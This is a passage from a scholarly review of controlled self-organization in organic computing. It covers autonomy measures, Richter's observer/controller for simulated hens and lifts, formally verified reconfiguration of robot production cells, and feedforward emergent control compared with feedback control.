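Ten traffic lights, each with eight possible green times, have $8^{10} = 2^{30}$ configurations, so $V_i$ is 30 bits. If the user can only pick one of eight goals, such as short waits or few stops, $V_e$ is 3 bits and $\alpha$ is 0.9. If an override also lets the user set every light by hand, there are $2^{33}$ external configurations, and $\alpha$ falls to −0.1. When $\alpha = 1$, the user has no choices. Schmeck calls this undesirable, and Tomforde and colleagues agree that neither full nor zero autonomy is a sensible aim.

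It seems odd that an override should make the lights less autonomous if nobody ever uses it. Schmeck's second measure, the *dynamic degree of autonomy*, counts only the control that somebody or something actually exerts:

$$\beta = \frac{\int_{t_1}^{t_2} \left(v_i(t) - v_e(t)\right)dt}{\int_{t_1}^{t_2} v_i(t)\,dt}.$$

Here $v_i(t)$ and $v_e(t)$ are the numbers of bits of internal and external control action at time $t$. Suppose the controller resets all ten lights every five minutes. In a day it makes 288 resets of 30 bits each, or 8,640 bits. If the user changes the goal twice and uses the full override once, these actions total 36 bits, and $\beta$ is about 0.996.

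Schmeck uses the two measures to define controlled self-organization, which has a small static degree and a high dynamic degree of self-organization. He gives a dynamic formula only for autonomy, but the definition makes good sense there, because the user could intervene in almost everything and hardly ever does. Ten lights with an override, for example, are under control all day but still set themselves on most days. This definition answers the charge of contradiction better than the corridor alone, because it separates the power to intervene from its use.

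The numbers themselves are less reliable. If a manufacturer gives each light sixteen green times instead of eight, $V_i$ rises to 40 bits, and without the override $\alpha$ rises from 0.9 to 0.925, although nobody has gained or lost any control over the traffic. Tomforde and Goller object to this dependence on a fixed encoding of configurations in bits. They propose comparing the configurations that the components adopt in two periods, with a measure that is zero when the distributions are the same. This measures how much a system is adapting rather than who controls it, and they concede that it can be used to rank changes but not to say that one is twice as strong as another.

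A more basic limitation is that both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ compare the user with the system as a whole. Schmeck and Müller-Schloer (2008), in *A Characterization of Key Properties of Environment-Mediated Multiagent Systems*, count a system as fully autonomous even if an internal observer/controller controls it completely. In the example, $\beta$ would still be 0.996 if one central computer dictated the green time of every light, leaving the lights no local choice. Autonomy in this sense is freedom from the user and doesn't cover the components' freedom from the centre, which the paradox also concerns.

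### One controller or many

Giovanna Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues made the same difficulty explicit in 2005 with a distinction that both Schmeck and Richter quote. A *strongly self-organizing* system changes its organization without any explicit central control, internal or external. A *weakly self-organizing* system reorganizes under an internal central control or plan. By this standard, placing the controller inside the system removes external control but not central control. A system with one observer/controller for the whole is at most weakly self-organizing whenever that controller does the reorganizing.

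This applies to much of the field's own work. Richter mainly studies a central observer/controller above components that do not themselves adapt, as in his simulated cage of hens. He concedes that controlled self-organization, which combines top-down and bottom-up design, "might be a contradiction by itself".

One defence of the central version is that the controller acts only when the system leaves the corridor of acceptable states, or is about to. Inside it, the components rearrange themselves with no central direction, so the system is strongly self-organizing most of the time and weakly so during interventions. This defence is convincing if interventions are rare and leave the components to work out the new arrangement. It is much less convincing if the controller prescribes the arrangement, because the components then carry out a central plan between interventions.

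The other defence appeals to the switch-off requirement. Gero Mühl and colleagues, whom Schmeck also quotes, require a self-organizing system to have decentralized control, meaning no central point of failure. An organic system seems to meet this requirement because it keeps running when its central controller fails. But without the controller, it may drift out of the corridor and have nothing to bring it back. The guarantee that the controller was added to provide therefore still has a central point of failure.

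Schmeck replies that the controller need not be central. Designers can give every component its own observer/controller, and can also add one for the whole system. If a system has $m$ components and $k$ controllers, he calls $k:m$ its *degree of self-organization*, provided that the system is adaptive and its components are highly autonomous. The system is strongly self-organized if $k \ge m$ and weakly self-organized if $k = 1$. Ten traffic lights with one central controller have a degree of 1:10. If each light has its own controller instead, the degree is 10:10, and adding a controller for the network makes it 11:10.

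The weakness of Schmeck's ratio is that it counts controllers without measuring how much authority each has. The 11:10 system is strongly self-organized by his definition, since it has more controllers than components. But if the eleventh controller could overrule the other ten at any time, Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues would have to call the system weakly self-organizing. The label also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In Schmeck's traffic example, a single crossing is weakly self-organized because one controller runs it, while the street network made up of such crossings is strongly self-organized.

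A system with a controller on every component and none above them meets the objection, because nothing in it is central and each component responds to what it finds around it. No controller sees the whole system, but this does no harm if the designer can divide the conditions for acceptability into parts that each component can check for itself and its neighbours. Engineers can write such conditions as an *invariant*, a logical formula that is true in every acceptable state and false in every other. A component that finds its part violated can try to repair it alone and involve its neighbours only if that fails.

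Some goals are harder to divide among local controllers. The controller at one crossing can measure the queue there, but not the average journey time across the city. Each controller could shorten its own queue by sending cars on to the next crossing, so every crossing could be acceptable by its local measure while traffic across the city got worse. To prevent this, the controllers could exchange data, or the city could add a controller for the whole network. Schmeck's open questions include when such coordination is necessary, how to balance self-organization against control, and whether anyone can guarantee a level of performance for these systems. *Special Issue on Organic Computing* (Würtz, Bellman and colleagues, 2010), a journal editorial, notes that all three articles in the issue tested their methods only in computer simulations.

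## Simulated hens dispersed by noise

Richter's hens are a simple test of the observer/controller, the layer that measures a collective and intervenes when its state becomes unacceptable. A single controller monitors forty simulated hens whose rules never change, and must break up a pattern they produce by themselves.

The pattern comes from farming, where hens in a crowded cage may chase a wounded hen and peck her to death. Richter puts the losses at up to half of the animals. Researchers at two universities in Hanover had already built a simulation that reproduced this behaviour, and Richter rebuilt it and added the controller. The hens stand in for any simple machines that react to their neighbours, and an earlier paper on the same scenario, by Mnif, Richter and colleagues (2007), was titled *Measurement and Control of Self-organised Behaviour in Robot Swarms*.

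### How the hens form a cluster

The cage is a walled grid of 30 by 30 squares with four feeding troughs, which act only as obstacles. Each square has room for one hen. In each time step, called a tick, a hen can move to one of the eight neighbouring squares or stay where she is. Her behaviour depends on which of five states she is in.

| State | When a hen is in it | What she does |
|---|---|---|
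| Idle | None of the other states applies | Wanders at random |
| Follower | She sees a wounded hen, or another follower, within 15 squares | Gets as close as she can, and pecks the wounded hen once she is beside her |
| Wounded | Her energy has fallen below a threshold | Flees from the hens around her, and heals while nobody pecks her |
| Frightened | There is noise on her square | Runs out of the noisy area |
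| Disturbed | She left the noise less than five ticks ago | Wanders at random and ignores wounded hens |

Occasionally the program wounds a hen by setting her energy to between 70 and 80 units out of 100. Each peck takes one unit from her, and she regains one unit per tick when nobody pecks her. A hen with 75 units would die within ten ticks if hens on all eight sides each pecked her once a tick. When a hen dies, another appears at a random place, so there are always forty.

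Each follower approaches one other hen, and because followers attract more followers, the flock closes in. The cluster moves about the cage with its victim and breaks up when she dies. It is emergent in the sense that no single hen has the pattern and none of these rules describes it. It would probably fail the test of surprise that Ronald and colleagues proposed, since anyone who knows that hens run towards a wounded hen can predict that they will cluster. The hens' information isn't very local either, because a hen in the middle of the cage can see as far as the walls.

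### An index of clustering

Richter lets the controller use only what a camera above the cage could record, which is the hens' positions, their headings and the deaths. It has no access to how much energy a hen has left. From the camera's data the observer computes one index for the hens' horizontal positions, one for their vertical positions and one for their headings. Each index is the entropy measure of organic computing, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

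$$e = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}.$$

Richter works through an example with five hens on a grid of three by three squares. One hen is in the left column, three are in the middle column and one is in the right column. The shares are 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, which gives an entropy $H$ of about 1.37 bits. Hens spread evenly over three columns would have an entropy of $\log_2 3$, or about 1.585 bits, so

$$e_x = \frac{1.585 - 1.37}{1.585} \approx 0.136.$$

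If the rows have the same shares, $e_y$ is also 0.136. Five hens tightly clustered in a plus sign have these shares, and so do five hens strung out along two walls in an L, with three hens in one column, one in each of the others, and the same split across the rows. Both indices are 0.136 for both arrangements because the formula does not depend on which columns are next to each other. Richter concedes that, in theory, the index cannot separate critical situations from harmless ones.

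The index worked well enough in practice. Without a controller, the horizontal index rose from about 0.25 to 0.6 or more as the hens closed in, stayed high while they pecked, and fell after the victim died. Richter also tried a cruder measure, which divides the cage into nine large squares and finds the one with the most hens. A learning controller that used this measure may have done slightly better at first, but by the end it was losing more hens than one that used the entropy index. Richter's explanation is that wounded hens always attract the others, so the scattered arrangements that would mislead the controller hardly ever occur. This is a good defence of the index for these hens, but it doesn't show that the index would work for components that move differently.

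### Noise as a means of control

Richter ruled out changing the hens' rules because nobody can change a hen's genes during an attack. He considered bright light, food and extra obstacles before choosing noise.

When the controller intervenes, it plays noise around the average position of all the hens, at a chosen intensity and for a chosen number of ticks. Louder noise covers a larger area. The hens inside it run out and then ignore the victim for five ticks, which gives her a chance to get away and heal. But noise drains the energy of every hen it reaches, and if it is too loud or lasts too long, it kills some of them. Hens in the middle of a cluster suffer most, since they can't leave until the hens around them move.

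The controller does not determine how any one intervention turns out, which according to Richter depends on how much energy the victim has left and how many hens happen to run in the same direction as she does.

### When control is worse than none

The simplest controller follows one fixed rule. It makes a noise whenever

$$(e_x \ge t_x \text{ and } e_y \ge t_y) \quad \text{or} \quad e_h \ge t_h,$$

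where $e_h$ is the index for headings and the $t$'s are thresholds. Richter kept $t_h$ at 0.3 and tried six values from 0.1 to 0.6 for each of the other thresholds, three durations (5, 10 and 15 ticks) and six intensities from 0 to 50. That makes 648 settings. He ran each of them for 10,000 ticks with 20 different random seeds.

With no control (noise intensity zero), an average of 336 hens died. The best rule, which set both position thresholds to 0.2 and used the loudest noise for the shortest time, reduced this by 73 per cent to 91. The next table gives average deaths for some of the other rules with five-tick noise and $t_y = 0.2$.

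| Threshold $t_x$ | No noise | Intensity 20 | Intensity 40 | Intensity 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 336 | 179 | 108 | 114 |
| 0.2 | 336 | 177 | 117 | 91 |
| 0.3 | 336 | 169 | 240 | 215 |
| 0.4 | 336 | 223 | 333 | 312 |
| 0.5 | 336 | 241 | 352 | 341 |
| 0.6 | 336 | 241 | 355 | 351 |

Loud noise gave the best results when the controller used it early and the worst when it waited. With the threshold at 0.6 and the intensity at 40, about 355 hens died, 19 more than with no control. The difference is small but probably not due to chance, because the standard error never exceeded 3.5 deaths for the ten best rules, for which Richter gives the spread between runs.

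This is probably because the hens are already packed together by the time the index reaches 0.6, so those in the middle stay in the noise and lose energy. The victim may also be too weak to recover by then. In these runs, the quieter noise, at intensity 20, never did as well as the best loud noise but never did worse than silence, so it is the better choice for someone unsure where to put the threshold.

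This result complicates the case for a wide corridor of acceptable states. In the cage, a high threshold let the hens reach a state in which loud noise did more harm than good. The controller worked as designed in these runs, detecting clusters and making noise at their centre. But Richter cared about the number of deaths, for which clustering was only a stand-in, and the noise could cause more deaths while breaking up a cluster.

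### A controller that learns

Finding the best fixed rule took 12,960 runs, or about 130 million ticks of simulated time. Nobody could do this with a real system, so Richter also built a controller that learns while the hens are moving about. It uses an *extended classifier system*, a learning method that maintains a collection of if-then rules, in this case up to 2,500 of them. Each rule links a range of values for the three indices to one particular noise and has an estimate of the reward to expect from it. The controller alternates between the rules that have worked best and rules picked at random, and it corrects the estimates as it goes. In the main experiments the reward for an action was

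$$r = \max(0,\; 40 - 10k),$$

where $k$ is the number of hens that died during the action. Staying silent also counted as an action.

The controller initially had 90 actions to choose from and failed to settle on a good set of rules within a million ticks. The same happened whenever it had more than 39 actions. It did learn with 15 actions, which combined durations of five to nine ticks with intensities of 0, 10 and 20. In the first 1,000 ticks 23 hens died, but the average over the whole million was about 12 deaths per 1,000 ticks.

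The best fixed rule lost about 9 hens per 1,000 ticks, and the learner never caught up with it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because that rule used an intensity of 50 and the learner could not go above 20. When fixed rules were held to the same limit, the best one lost 17,676 hens in a million ticks and the learner lost 12,210, which is 31 per cent fewer. The learner was behind for the first 5,000 ticks and ahead by tick 7,500. Its advantage is that it can use different noises in different situations, whereas the fixed rule has only one.

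The fewest hens died when Richter combined the two methods. He set thresholds by hand to decide when the controller should act, and let it learn only which noise to make. With the best thresholds, about 81 hens died in 10,000 ticks. He does not consider this a fair comparison with the controller that learned from scratch, because finding good thresholds takes the kind of long search that learning was supposed to replace.

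Richter also tested the fuller version of the observer/controller, which tests unfamiliar actions in a simulation before using them. He gave it an exact copy of the cage, which no controller of a real system would have. Yet it saved at most one or two hens per 1,000 ticks. One reason he gives is that the indices leave out the hens' energy. The same three values can describe a cluster of healthy hens or a cluster of slightly wounded ones, and the same noise affects them differently. The result of a single simulation is therefore a poor guide to the next situation with the same values.

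### What the noise left to the hens

The controller changed only the hens' surroundings, not their rules, so it passes Ay and colleagues' test for outside influence. The test is easy to pass here because the rules already included a response to noise. Richter's simulated hens always run from noise, but real hens might get used to it.

The fixed rule did not remove the pattern completely. The index still rose and fell as hens began to gather, but the long phase in which they stayed together disappeared. Richter wanted to suppress the pattern, so this loss does not count against his method. It is harder to judge how much local choice the hens kept.

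A frightened hen can do nothing but run, so whether emergence survives depends on how often the controller makes a noise. Richter counts about 140 interventions per 1,000 ticks for the learner by the end of its run, and less than half as many for the best fixed rule under the same limit on intensity. The learner's figure probably includes silent actions, because it starts a new action as soon as the last one ends, and actions averaging seven ticks would total 143. The fixed rule made fewer than 70 noises of five ticks each, so the cage was noisy for up to about a third of the time. Hens outside the noisy area carried on as before, but this is still a lot of intervention for a controller that is supposed to step in only when something goes wrong.

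Richter argues that a controller should reach its goal with as few interventions as possible, because frightened hens don't eat and so grow slowly. But the reward in his main experiments counts only deaths, so the learner has no incentive to avoid noise that kills no hens. An action that frightens the whole flock without killing any earns the full 40 points, the same as staying silent when no hens die.

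The experiment also gives little evidence about novelty. Hens with five fixed states have few ways to behave unexpectedly, and Richter measured deaths and interventions rather than new kinds of behaviour. The controllers lowered the average number of deaths, but none guaranteed a maximum.

### Lifts that bunch together

Lifts in tall buildings produce a similar unwanted order. Under a common rule, each lift stops at the nearest call in its direction of travel and turns round only when there are no more calls ahead. This works well for one lift, but several lifts that follow the rule independently tend to fall into step and travel up and down together. They then serve the building like one very large lift, and passengers wait longer. *Using Organic Computing to Control Bunching Effects* (Ribock, Richter and Schmeck, 2008) uses an observer/controller to prevent this. Richter describes how the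 controller hides some calls from a lift that has fallen behind, so that it passes those floors and catches up while still following its original rule. He reports significantly better performance, but the tests covered only traffic between floors, not the morning rush, when almost everyone gets in at the lobby. He is unsure whether bunching is the right thing to measure during that rush.

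## A production cell that reorganizes itself within proven limits

Richter's controllers came with no guarantee, but anyone who wants approval for a self-organizing machine in a factory or an aircraft needs one. Wolfgang Reif's group at the University of Augsburg has tried to provide it by mathematical proof. In their method, the *Restore Invariant Approach*, engineers write the corridor as a formula called an invariant. Whenever something makes the formula false, the system has to reorganize itself until the formula is true again.

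Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif (2006) introduced the approach in *Formal modeling and verification of systems with self-x properties* ("self-x" is shorthand for self-healing, self-configuring and the like). Their example is a small production cell in which three robots process workpieces and two driverless carts carry the workpieces between them. Each workpiece needs a hole drilled, a screw inserted and the screw tightened, in that order. Every robot has the tools for all three jobs, but changing tools takes time, so each robot normally does one. In a conventional line, a single broken drill would stop production until a person stepped in.

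### One breakdown, step by step

The production cell has three robots, called A, B and C here. At first B drills, A inserts the screws and C tightens them. *A specification and construction paradigm for organic computing systems* (Güdemann, Nafz and colleagues, 2008) describes what happens when two of A's tools break, one after the other.

Robot A's drill breaks first. A was not drilling, so the cell carries on as before. Then A's inserting tool breaks, and A can no longer do its job. The observer detects this and alerts the controller. *Formal modeling and verification of self-\* systems based on observer/controller-architectures* (Nafz, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2013) describes a version in which the controller then stops the robots, so that none of them acts on the old plan while it is changing.

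Three robots can divide three jobs, one job each, in six ways. Robot A can now only tighten, so two of the six remain. In one of them, B keeps drilling while A and C swap jobs.

| Robot | Working tools | Job before | Job after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tighten | Insert | Tighten |
| B | Drill, insert, tighten | Drill | Drill |
| C | Drill, insert, tighten | Tighten | Insert |

The carts need new routes too. Until now one cart has taken workpieces from B to A and the other from A to C. If they kept to these routes, A would try to tighten screws that C had not yet inserted. The first cart must now go from B to C and the second from C to A. Once the robots and carts have their new instructions, production resumes. In the 2006 model, half-finished workpieces go back to the start, and a robot lets a workpiece through if its job on that piece is already done.

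The cell can do this only because it has spare tools. It has nine tools, and at least three must break, for example all three drills, before no assignment is left. It can survive six breakages if the three remaining tools are of different kinds and on different robots. Hoffmann, Nafz and colleagues (2011), in *Developing Self-Organizing Robotic Cells using Organic Computing Principles*, point out that it matters how the spares are distributed. If one robot had all three drills, the cell could survive two broken drills but not the loss of that robot.

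### The corridor as a formula

Nafz, Seebach and colleagues (2011), in *Constraining self-organisation through corridors of correct behaviour*, give the general version. Let $S$ be the set of all states of the system, and let INV be the invariant. It divides the states into two sets:

$$S_{\text{func}} = \{\sigma \in S : \text{INV}(\sigma)\}, \qquad S_{\text{reconf}} = S \setminus S_{\text{func}}.$$

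The system can do its work in the *functional states* but has to reorganize when it is in one of the *reconfiguration states*. Schmeck's framework distinguishes states that allow recovery from dead states, which do not, but here $S_{\text{reconf}}$ includes both, and the system is assumed to keep trying to recover. The group calls the condition an "invariant" because the system's goal is to keep it true, although the word usually means a condition that never fails and this one does.

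INV combines many smaller conditions on the *roles* of the robots and carts. A role specifies where a component gets a workpiece, which jobs it does, and where the workpiece goes next. One condition is that no role requires a tool that the component lacks:

$$\forall a\;\, \forall r \in R(a):\;\, \text{needs}(r) \subseteq \text{has}(a).$$

Here $R(a)$ is the set of roles of component $a$. When A's inserting tool broke, A still had a role that needed it, so the condition became false. Another condition is that handovers match. If $a$ has a role that passes workpieces to $b$, then $b$ must have a role that accepts them from $a$:

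$$\forall a, b\;\, \forall r \in R(a):\;\, \text{to}(r) = b \;\rightarrow\; \exists r' \in R(b):\; \text{from}(r') = a.$$

Each robot can check the tool condition itself. The handover condition fails when a whole robot or cart breaks down, and then its neighbours have to detect that it has stopped sending its regular "alive" messages.

These two conditions are not enough. Both would hold if no robot or cart had any role, but the cell would produce nothing. The invariant must therefore also require, for example, that each tool a workpiece needs has a robot assigned to use it.

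The system must also meet a requirement about what happens when INV fails:

$$\Box\big(\neg\text{INV} \rightarrow \Diamond(\text{INV} \vee \Theta)\big).$$

The box means "now and at all later times", and the diamond means "now or at some later time". $\Theta$ is a condition under which the system may give up. The formula means that whenever the invariant is false, eventually either it is true again or $\Theta$ holds.

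The choice of $\Theta$ determines how strict the requirement is. If $\Theta$ is always false, every repair has to succeed, which is impossible once the spare tools have run out. If $\Theta$ means only that the algorithm has found no solution, a controller that always gave up immediately would meet the requirement. $\Theta$ is more useful if it means that the system can no longer reach any functional state.

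### Two proofs and a checker

The group wants to prove some property $P$ of the whole system. For the cell, $P$ is that the robots never do the jobs in the wrong order and that every workpiece that leaves is finished. Nafz and colleagues divide the task into two proofs:

$$\text{SYS}_{\text{func}} \wedge \text{Spec} \models P, \qquad \text{OC} \models \text{Spec}.$$

$\text{SYS}_{\text{func}}$ stands for the robots and carts, OC for the observer/controller, and Spec for the requirement on repairs. The symbol $\models$ means that whatever satisfies the left side also satisfies the right. The first proof shows that the robots and carts work correctly if repairs meet the requirement, and the second shows that repairs do meet it. Engineers can then replace the repair algorithm without repeating the first proof.

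For the first proof, the group takes one robot at a time and proves that it behaves in a certain way as long as everything around it meets certain conditions, for instance that nothing changes the robot's job while it is working. A general theorem combines these local results into one about the whole cell. If the robots are identical, one local proof covers any finite number of them, even if some leave or join during operation.

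In 2006 Güdemann and colleagues used a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a finite model. Tools in the model could break at any moment. Assuming that repairs were correct, they confirmed that every workpiece would get all three jobs as long as a correct assignment remained possible, and that the jobs would never be done in the wrong order. The check covers combinations and timings of breakages that no one would think to test.

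The second proof is harder because the controller may use a genetic algorithm or a learning method that sometimes returns wrong answers. The group solves this with a *result checker*, a short program that examines each proposed configuration before it takes effect. The checker passes on configurations that satisfy the invariant and blocks the rest, reporting which conditions they violate. Engineers need to verify only the checker, which is much simpler than the algorithm, just as it is easier to check a timetable for clashes than to draw one up.

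In 2011 the group presented a verified checker as enough to meet the repair requirement. In their more careful 2013 chapter, Nafz and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can establish only that the invariant is true when a robot goes back to work, not that the algorithm will ever finish. This is a *safety* property, which means that something bad never happens. The "eventually" in the requirement makes it a *liveness* property, which means that something good must happen at some point. If the algorithm proposed only bad configurations, the checker would block them all, and the cell would stand still for ever without breaking the safety guarantee.

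### Repair without a centre

A central controller can find new roles with a *constraint solver*, a standard program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. In the 2008 simulation, this took a couple of seconds for three robots, five carts and two storage units. But the number of possible solutions can grow exponentially with the number of components, and if the controller fails, nothing can repair the cell.

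In *Decentralized reconfiguration for self-organizing resource-flow systems based on local knowledge*, Anders, Seebach and colleagues (2011) let the components repair the system themselves by forming temporary groups called *coalitions*. In their example, four robots on a car production line weld the body, insert the motor, attach the exhaust and insert the lights. Carts carry the cars from each robot to the next. The motor robot loses its ability to insert motors, but it can still weld bodies and attach exhausts.

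The motor robot detects the fault and becomes the leader of a new coalition. It has information only about the carts it can exchange cars with, so it can't yet tell which other robot can insert motors. It invites the cart that takes its cars to the exhaust robot, finds out about the exhaust robot from that cart, and invites that robot too. The exhaust robot can insert motors and could do both jobs, but the algorithm favors keeping more robots busy, so the two robots swap jobs. The leader then brings in the carts on either side of the pair, because one must now deliver to a different robot and the other must collect from a different one. The cart between the two robots reverses direction, and the coalition then breaks up. The welding and lights robots keep their roles throughout.

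If the cart between the two robots breaks down completely, both robots detect the failure and each starts a coalition. When one coalition tries to recruit a member of the other, the two merge under one leader. Together, the members have enough information to work out what the lost cart was doing.

A local repair also restores the invariant for the whole system, provided that the invariant held before the fault, the solver works correctly and nothing outside the coalition breaks during the repair. The carts at the coalition's edge connect the changed part to the unchanged rest. Anders and colleagues concede that a coalition can miss a solution that a central controller would find, for instance if no chain of contacts leads to the robot it needs.

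They tested the method on ten randomly generated systems, each with 24 components and a task of 24 jobs. In the systems with the least redundancy, each component could do two jobs and had three partners to receive from and three to deliver to. In those with the most, each could do twelve jobs and had eighteen partners in each direction. With the most redundancy, the average coalition had about four members, nearly the minimum needed to handle a broken tool. The time to form a coalition was roughly inversely proportional to the redundancy.

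These results are encouraging, but they come from only two systems at each level of redundancy, and the times leave out the constraint solver, which still had to work out the new roles. In a second test, on low-redundancy systems of 8, 16 and 24 components, the coalitions grew with the system. Nafz and colleagues write that local repair makes the method applicable to systems of unlimited size, but Anders and colleagues recommend more redundancy for larger systems.

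Coalitions also leave more decisions to the components than a central solver does. The solver is a single program that assigns every role, so the robots have little local choice. In a coalition, the leader still decides for the others, but any component that detects a fault can become leader, and it leads only until the repair is done.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The cell leaves the corridor whenever a tool in use breaks, and the guarantee that it will "eventually" return sets no deadline. If failures can happen arbitrarily often, nobody can guarantee any progress.

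This matters less in the cell than elsewhere, because a robot that stops inserting screws does no harm. Nafz and colleagues also apply their approach to groups of small power plants that share a schedule, and these plants cannot stop when a forecast proves wrong. They follow the old schedule until a new one is ready, while a separate mechanism makes small corrections to their output. The guarantee of a stable grid therefore also depends on what the plants do outside the corridor, and it assumes there is enough power to meet demand.

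The invariant may also omit something important. When Güdemann and colleagues simulated their cell, they found that a new assignment could make carts collide, because the invariant did not cover the cell's layout. They had also left out the details of communication, and with them *deadlocks*, in which machines wait for one another indefinitely. The group returned to deadlocks in *On deadlocks and fairness in self-organizing resource-flow systems* (Steghöfer, Mandrekar and colleagues, 2010) and *Deadlock avoidance for multiple tasks in a self-organizing production cell* (Hirsch, Neumayer and colleagues, 2020). The correctness of invariants was still an open question in the 2008 paper. The group had found no counterexample, but had not proved that its invariant separated working states from faulty ones.

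Detection is another weak point because the observer relies on sensors to track which tools are working. If a sensor misses a broken drill, the formula remains true and the cell keeps sending out workpieces without holes.

### Whether formal design can suffice

In *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods* (2004), Edmonds and Bryson argue that design and proof cannot be enough for complex systems of many agents. Part of their argument uses the halting problem to show that no general procedure can turn every formal specification into a program that meets it, or decide whether any given program meets a given specification. The difficulty arises even with very simple agents. In their example, each agent has a store of tokens and a few fixed plans. It can only give tokens away and choose its next plan by testing whether some agent's store is empty, yet a system of these agents can carry out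 any computation that a computer can.

The Augsburg group can give the same reply as Tabatabaei Ghomi, that engineers need a method only for the class of systems they have chosen. People also guide the group's proofs with the help of software. The result checker has an even easier task. It tests whether a finite list of roles satisfies a formula, which always takes a finite number of steps, and never has to predict what a program will do.

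Edmonds and Bryson's other argument is harder to answer. They point out that designers often don't know exactly where a system will operate, and that people change their behaviour once it is in use. For example, a system for detecting fraud changes the kind of fraud that people attempt. A specification can therefore be wrong or out of date even if the program meets it perfectly. They want developers to publish software with testable hypotheses about its behaviour and a record of the conditions under which each hypothesis has held.

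The colliding carts support Edmonds and Bryson's criticism of a purely formal approach. The group discovered the collisions by running a simulation, and no proof from the original invariant could have revealed them, because the invariant did not include the carts' positions. But this is an argument for using experiments as well as proofs, because experiments alone would give the engineers a bound that holds only under conditions like those they had tried, as with Ronald and Sipper's face scanner. Edmonds and Bryson call the purely formal approach they attack a "straw man" and ask for a better balance between design and testing.

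### Whether anything emerges

Hoffmann and colleagues describe the corridor as a way to get controlled emergence, and write that emergent behaviour inside it is "approved and even desired". A critic can reply that nothing emerges in the cell. The controller searches for an assignment that meets a list of conditions. Anyone can write down all six possible assignments in advance, and people gave the cell the order of the jobs as part of its task.

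The critic is largely right about the three-robot cell with a central solver. The assignment comes from one program's search rather than from interaction between the robots, and it can't surprise anyone who has listed the six possible assignments. The engineers have shown that a machine can reorganize itself within proven limits, which is useful whether or not anything emerges.

The objection is weaker against coalitions. No rule states the route that cars take through the factory, and no component needs information about the whole route. It results from many local repairs and depends on their history. Even in the small cell, if somebody mended A's tools after the swap, A would go on tightening, because the invariant would still be true and nothing would trigger a change. With 24 components doing one job each, there could be up to $24!$ (about $6 \times 10^{23}$) assignments, although the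 available tools rule out most of them. An engineer would probably have to simulate the repairs one by one to find out which assignment the system will be in after a long series of faults. This is close to Bedau's weak emergence. The novelty is still narrow, since every outcome is another way of sharing out the same jobs.

The group's best reply is that the checker works the same way wherever a configuration comes from. Hoffmann and colleagues mention another method, in which a request for help spreads from neighbour to neighbour until some of them can solve the problem by exchanging roles. If such a process is emergent, the checker does not make it less so, because the checker blocks only results that violate the invariant.

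This works because a new configuration is only a proposal until the robots act on it, so they can wait while the checker examines it. A traffic jam or a cluster of hens has no proposal stage, because it forms through the movements that a checker would have to approve.

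## Setting local rules with no controller in the loop

When there is no proposal for a checker to examine, a designer can still do all the controlling beforehand by choosing local rules that will lead to an acceptable pattern. Dittrich and Kreyssig call this *emergent control* and offer it as a way out of the paradox.

In their scheme, the user states a goal for the whole system, such as a number of objects or clusters. A "macro to micro translator" turns the goal into rules or settings for the components, which then run by themselves. Nothing measures the whole system afterwards unless the user looks and decides to intervene, so the control is feedforward, unlike an observer/controller's.

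### Keeping a number constant

Suppose the user wants a system to hold $x_r$ objects. A feedback controller counts the objects, $x$, and adds or removes them in proportion to the difference:

$$\dot{x} = k(x_r - x).$$

Emergent control uses two local rules instead. New objects appear at a constant rate $k_1$, and each existing object vanishes at random at a rate $k_2$. If there are many objects, their number follows

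$$\dot{x} = k_1 - k_2 x,$$

which is the same equation if $k_1 = kx_r$ and $k_2 = k$. Take a target of 100 objects and a $k$ of 0.1 per minute. Ten objects then appear every minute, and each object has about a one in ten chance of vanishing in that time. If there are 150 objects, they vanish at a rate of 15 per minute while new ones appear at a rate of 10, so the number falls by 5 per minute. The feedback controller would count 150 and remove 5 per minute. Under the local rules, no object has any information about the total. The number returns to 100 because a larger population loses more objects.

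The two methods share an equation but differ in ways it doesn't show. At the target, the feedback controller does nothing, but under the local rules about ten objects still appear and ten vanish every minute. Because this happens at random, the number keeps fluctuating around 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Dittrich and Kreyssig conclude that comparing the two methods requires modelling the individual components.

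The example illustrates emergence poorly. Dittrich and Kreyssig adopt Bedau's notion of weak emergence but admit they relax it here, since anyone can work out the total from the equation. The objects also don't interact, so the example shows only that local rules can replace a controller.

### The comparison on a grid

For a more detailed comparison, Dittrich and Kreyssig simulated a 100 by 100 grid in which each field could hold one molecule. The grid started empty, with a target of 2,500 molecules. After 30 steps they raised the target to 5,000.

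Under the local rules, each empty field gained a molecule with probability $kx_r$ and each molecule vanished with probability $k$, where $k$ was 1 and $x_r$ is now the target share of full fields (0.25 at first). The feedback controller counted the molecules in the last 83 columns, estimated the total, and added or removed the difference from the target at the left-hand side. From there the molecules spread by moving at random into empty neighbouring fields.

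The local rules kept the number almost exactly on target and followed the change at once. Feedback took at least 20 steps to bring the number to an acceptable level and was still oscillating around 2,500. After the change it oscillated more strongly around 5,000. But feedback created and deleted fewer molecules. Dittrich and Kreyssig infer that feedback tends to require less intervention but becomes unstable in large, decentralized systems.

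Much of this result depends on how the comparison was designed. The controller acts on the left but does not count the first 17 columns, and a molecule moves at most one field per step. A molecule placed in the first column therefore takes at least 17 steps to enter the count. Until then the controller registers a shortage and adds more molecules, which later arrive as a surplus. Strong feedback with a long delay usually oscillates. A controller that could count the whole grid and place molecules anywhere would reach 2,500 in one step and then stop, so it would use fewer resources and be more accurate than the local rules. Many large systems don't allow this, so a delay is a fair assumption for them, but the designers chose its length.

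Setting $k = 1$ helps the local rules just as much. Every molecule vanishes at every step, so the rules refill an empty grid each time and no error can persist. This takes about 2,500 deletions and 2,500 creations per step at the first target, and twice as many at the second. A smaller $k$ would require fewer of both, but the rules as described would then miss the target. Only empty fields gain molecules, so with a very small $k$ the number of molecules would settle near 2,000 instead of 2,500. A designer could correct this by raising the probability of creation, but the error shows that translating a goal into local rules takes care even when the components barely affect one another.

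Dittrich and Kreyssig also leave diffusion and measurement out of their count of the work each method takes, although the controller has to read 8,300 fields at every step. If reading a field took as much work as changing one, feedback would take more work than local rules at the first target. They also don't count the work of sending a new target to 10,000 fields at once. They call their quantitative analysis "not convincing yet", which seems right. It identifies a real trade-off between the delay of central feedback and the constant work of local rules, but its numbers are little help in estimating how large that trade-off would be elsewhere.

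### Steering the number of clusters

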